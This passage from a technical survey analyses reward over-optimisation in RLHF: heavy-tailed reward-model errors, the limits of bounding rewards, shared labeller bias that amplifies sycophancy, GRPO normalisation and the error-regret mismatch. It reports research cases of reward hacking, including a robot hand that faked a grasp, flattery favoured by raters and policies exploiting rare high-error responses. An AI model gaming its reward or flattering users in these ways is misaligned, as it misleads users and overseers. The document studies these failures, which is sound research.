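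For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could raise the share of responses with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 0.5%, which adds at least 5 to the average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.07. With errors above a million, a share of 0.0005% is enough, and the divergence falls to 0.00014. If the tail were e^(−t) instead, each of these changes would require a divergence of about 5. If true values have light tails, the policy's true value returns to its starting level as the divergence approaches zero, even though its reward is very high.

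The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, in which case real gains are still possible. They also found little sign of heavy tails in practice. The scores that one 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 short texts from a chat model looked roughly normal. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the chat model was so unlikely to produce this string that using it 1% of the time would mean a divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

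A bound rules out this failure. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy at divergence K can raise its average reward by at most √(K/2), which is 0.008 at K = 0.00014. The bound has to apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the *average* reward makes the problem worse. Once the average is high, the policy can improve its objective only by lowering the divergence, and it can do that by concentrating on a few responses with extreme errors.

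### Why light tails are not enough

A bounded error has light tails, but Kwa and colleagues' positive result also requires true values to have light tails, be independent of the errors, and have no upper limit. They prove that lowering β raises the true value without limit under these conditions.

If the error X is independent of the true value V, the policy produces good and bad responses in the same proportions as if it had trained on V itself. The closed form multiplies each starting probability by e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of V, so it cancels.

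If the learned reward and the true value both range from 0 to 1, the reward's errors can't be independent of the true value unless they are always zero, because a perfect response can't be scored too high and a worthless one can't be scored too low. This dependence can be harmless. For example, random errors in pass-or-fail rewards also depend on the true value, but they leave the best policy unchanged. However, the theorem requires independent errors, so it no longer offers any assurance.

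Kwa and colleagues also show that it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of true value. In their example, true values follow a standard normal distribution. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses, whose true values lie between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. About one response in 800 then scores above 6, and fewer than one in a million of those has a true value above 6. The rest are mediocre responses with large positive errors. Clipping or squashing the rewards would leave the same responses at the top. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a link between error and true value explains why over-optimisation occurs even with light-tailed reward models.

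### Errors that most labellers share

If 60% of labellers prefer a flattering answer to a more accurate one, the learned reward gap is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 in favour of flattery. Bounding the reward with any increasing function keeps that gap positive. A sigmoid also makes the bias larger relative to large real differences, because it compresses large gaps more than moderate ones. Before the sigmoid is applied, the bias is 8% as large as a real difference of 5 points. Afterwards, the two gaps measured from the reference are 0.10 and 0.49, so the bias is 20% as large.

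Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how optimisation increases such a bias. To a first approximation, training makes a model agree with users' stated beliefs more often if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than the rest under the starting policy. The size of the gap affects how fast this happens. If agreement raises a bounded reward by 0.1, then at β = 0.1 the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, which can reorder responses in a way that a bound can't.

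Collecting more labels doesn't remove a shared bias either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that changes in raters' moods and attention average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference. If stressful working conditions push most raters in one direction, the shift doesn't average out. Correlated errors also make the data less informative. With a correlation of 0.1 between raters, 100 raters provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The paper proposes ways to test for this bias but doesn't measure it.

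### Does tolerance of random noise say anything about human bias?

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, starts from a claim in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on AI risk, the *List of Lethalities*. Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learned their ratings perfectly would also learn the errors, and maximising those ratings would be fatal.

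One objection is that neural networks can tolerate a lot of label noise. Image classifiers have learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. If human errors had a similar effect, they would make a system slightly worse rather than dangerous.

Even with twenty random labels added for each correct one, the correct label was still the most common. With ten digits, twenty random labels include two correct ones on average, so the right digit receives three of the 21 labels and each wrong digit receives two. When researchers concentrated the errors until one wrong label was as common as the right one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Yudkowsky's claim is about cases where most raters choose the wrong answer, so a network that learns the majority view learns their mistake.

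Pessimists and optimists can both accept this and still disagree about how much damage follows. Pessimists cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human comparisons to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. They expect more capable models to find such tricks more easily, particularly after training on huge amounts of text about how people think. Optimists answer that the robot learned from scratch, whereas a language model gets most of its behaviour from ordinary text before feedback adjusts it. In an early experiment on summaries, human judges rated quality higher after the model moved a little way from its starting policy, and lower only after larger moves. On this view, how far a model exploits its raters has to be measured.

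Tolerating random flips doesn't show that a method can handle comparisons that most people get wrong. But systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that shifting ratings systematically barely affected a reward model, while accuracy fell to 80% when a quarter of the labels were random and to 72% when three quarters were. Position bias also did little harm in Yu's LunarLander experiments. A bias that labellers share is most dangerous when it favours something the policy can learn to produce, such as flattery or a misleading camera angle.

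In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF. It scored the response that people had rejected higher on 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect bad labels that the reward model didn't learn, although the two models could also share a bias. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone made the reward model contradict human preferences more often. Bounding its scores would not remove this sensitivity to tone.

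### Real improvements on the flat part of the curve

A sigmoid turns centred rewards of 5 and 7 into 0.993 and 0.999, a difference of 0.006. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people comparing the two responses would choose the better one 88% of the time. But if both responses were equally likely before training and β = 0.1, the trained policy would favour the better one by odds of only 1.06 to 1. The sigmoid shrinks the gap by the same amount whether it comes from a better answer or from an error in the reward model.

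A stronger reference response would restore the signal. If the reference also scored 5, the two rewards would be 0.50 and 0.88. But raising the reference as the policy improves also lets spurious scores keep increasing, as happened when Fu and colleagues clipped rewards around a running mean.

In some tasks, the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where profits are heavy-tailed. Limiting the reward for profits to a fixed range would remove the agent's incentive to pay attention to very large gains and losses. The bound would then be an error in the reward, and it could lead the agent to choose the wrong strategy, as with the gambles between safe and risky actions.

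### When normalisation enlarges small differences again

How much GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes a bound depends on the type of bounded reward. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, show that pass-or-fail rewards are fairly safe from this effect. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one fail, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division changes the relative scale of different groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

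Fractional rewards have no such limit. Li, Jiang and colleagues train models to recommend films, and one possible reward is the share of people who suggested a title. If one list names a title that one person in 40 suggested and the other seven lists score zero, the first list's advantage is 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had suggested the title. The researchers call this a worst case. With controls on list length, models trained with the fractional reward did about as well as those trained with a pass-or-fail one.

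Dividing squashed rewards by the standard deviation of each prompt's group doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise within the group, but it gives a noisy group as much influence as an informative one. Suppose real differences in reward have a standard deviation of 0.2 on one prompt and 0.002 on another, where nearly every response has saturated. Noise added after the squash, for example by a small length bonus, has a standard deviation of 0.01 on both. Without the division, the saturated prompt's updates are about a twentieth as large as the other's. With it, they are equally large, and 96% of their variance is noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result that, for a fixed amount of noise, the minimum squared error of a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

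In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% with a learned reward, but had little effect on maths problems with pass-or-fail rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports a different problem. Its forecasting agents were trained with scoring rules that give the best expected score for honest probabilities, and standardising the scores within groups made their forecasts overconfident. The outcome they rated most likely was still right about as often as before.

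Fu and colleagues saw no over-optimisation in their first GRPO runs, but found it when they later tested more models. With Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, the win rate under the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52% while the learned reward kept rising. PAR showed the same pattern, but its win rate ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B was stable under both rewards, and its final win rate was slightly higher with the raw reward (84%) than with PAR (81%). They did not repeat these runs without the division, so its role in the decline is unknown.

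### Errors in the reference response

A sigmoid also makes training sensitive to errors in the reference response's score. The table shows two responses whose correct centred rewards are 0 and 2, with β = 0.1 and a starting policy that produces both equally often.

| Reference score | Lead of the better response | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.38 | 45 to 1 |
| 4 points too high | 0.10 | 2.8 to 1 |
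| 4 points too low | 0.016 | 1.2 to 1 |

A single error in the reference score therefore weakens the training signal for every response to the prompt. In this case, the signal weakens more when the reference score is too low, because both responses then lie on the flat top of the curve. Averaging over several references, as PAR does, reduces this risk.

The choice of reference can add noise even if nobody makes a mistake. The film recommender is a close parallel, since the usual method grades all eight lists against one randomly chosen person's suggestions. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of comparisons, every list received the same score, so the model learned nothing from them. When they rewarded any title that at least one person had suggested, training took 25% to 53% as many steps to match the score the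 usual method reached after 2,000 steps.

### A small average error can still produce a bad policy

Developers usually test a reward model on data like its training data, but optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare in that data. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) call the result an "error-regret mismatch". Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution safe if every reward model with a small enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret.

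Fluri and colleagues show that if the data cover every possible action, some error threshold is small enough to make the data safe. But the threshold they derive is proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so it is far too small to reach for a language model with a vast number of possible responses. For any fixed threshold, the data are unsafe if some bad policy uses only actions that are rare enough in the data. They prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty. Their example is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data contain almost no such answers, so a reward model could score them highly with hardly any increase in its average error.

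Even with a bounded reward, a reward model with a small average error can lead training to favor harmful responses. Suppose one in 10,000 responses from the starting policy is harmful and deserves a reward of 0, but the reward model gives it the maximum of 1. The model correctly gives every other response 0.5, so its average error is only 0.0001. After training with a KL penalty of weight β, harmful responses make up 1.5% of the total at β = 0.1, 69% at β = 0.05 and almost 100% at β = 0.02. Without a bound, a large enough error could make almost all responses harmful at any β.

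Fluri and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case analysis. It shows that a harmful reward model can fit the data well, not that training is likely to produce one. Deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts, and Fluri and colleagues leave open how many real failures such reward models cause.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same mismatch without constructing a worst case. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on about 52,000 error-free comparisons each.

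| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front in the training data. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, so it gave the highest rewards when the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. When Tien and colleagues added simulated labelling noise, the policies got much worse while test accuracy stayed high. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave an average of 45 to a policy that spun the arm rapidly and 3.4 to one trained on the true reward. Squashing those totals would have narrowed the difference, but the spinning policy would almost certainly still have scored higher.
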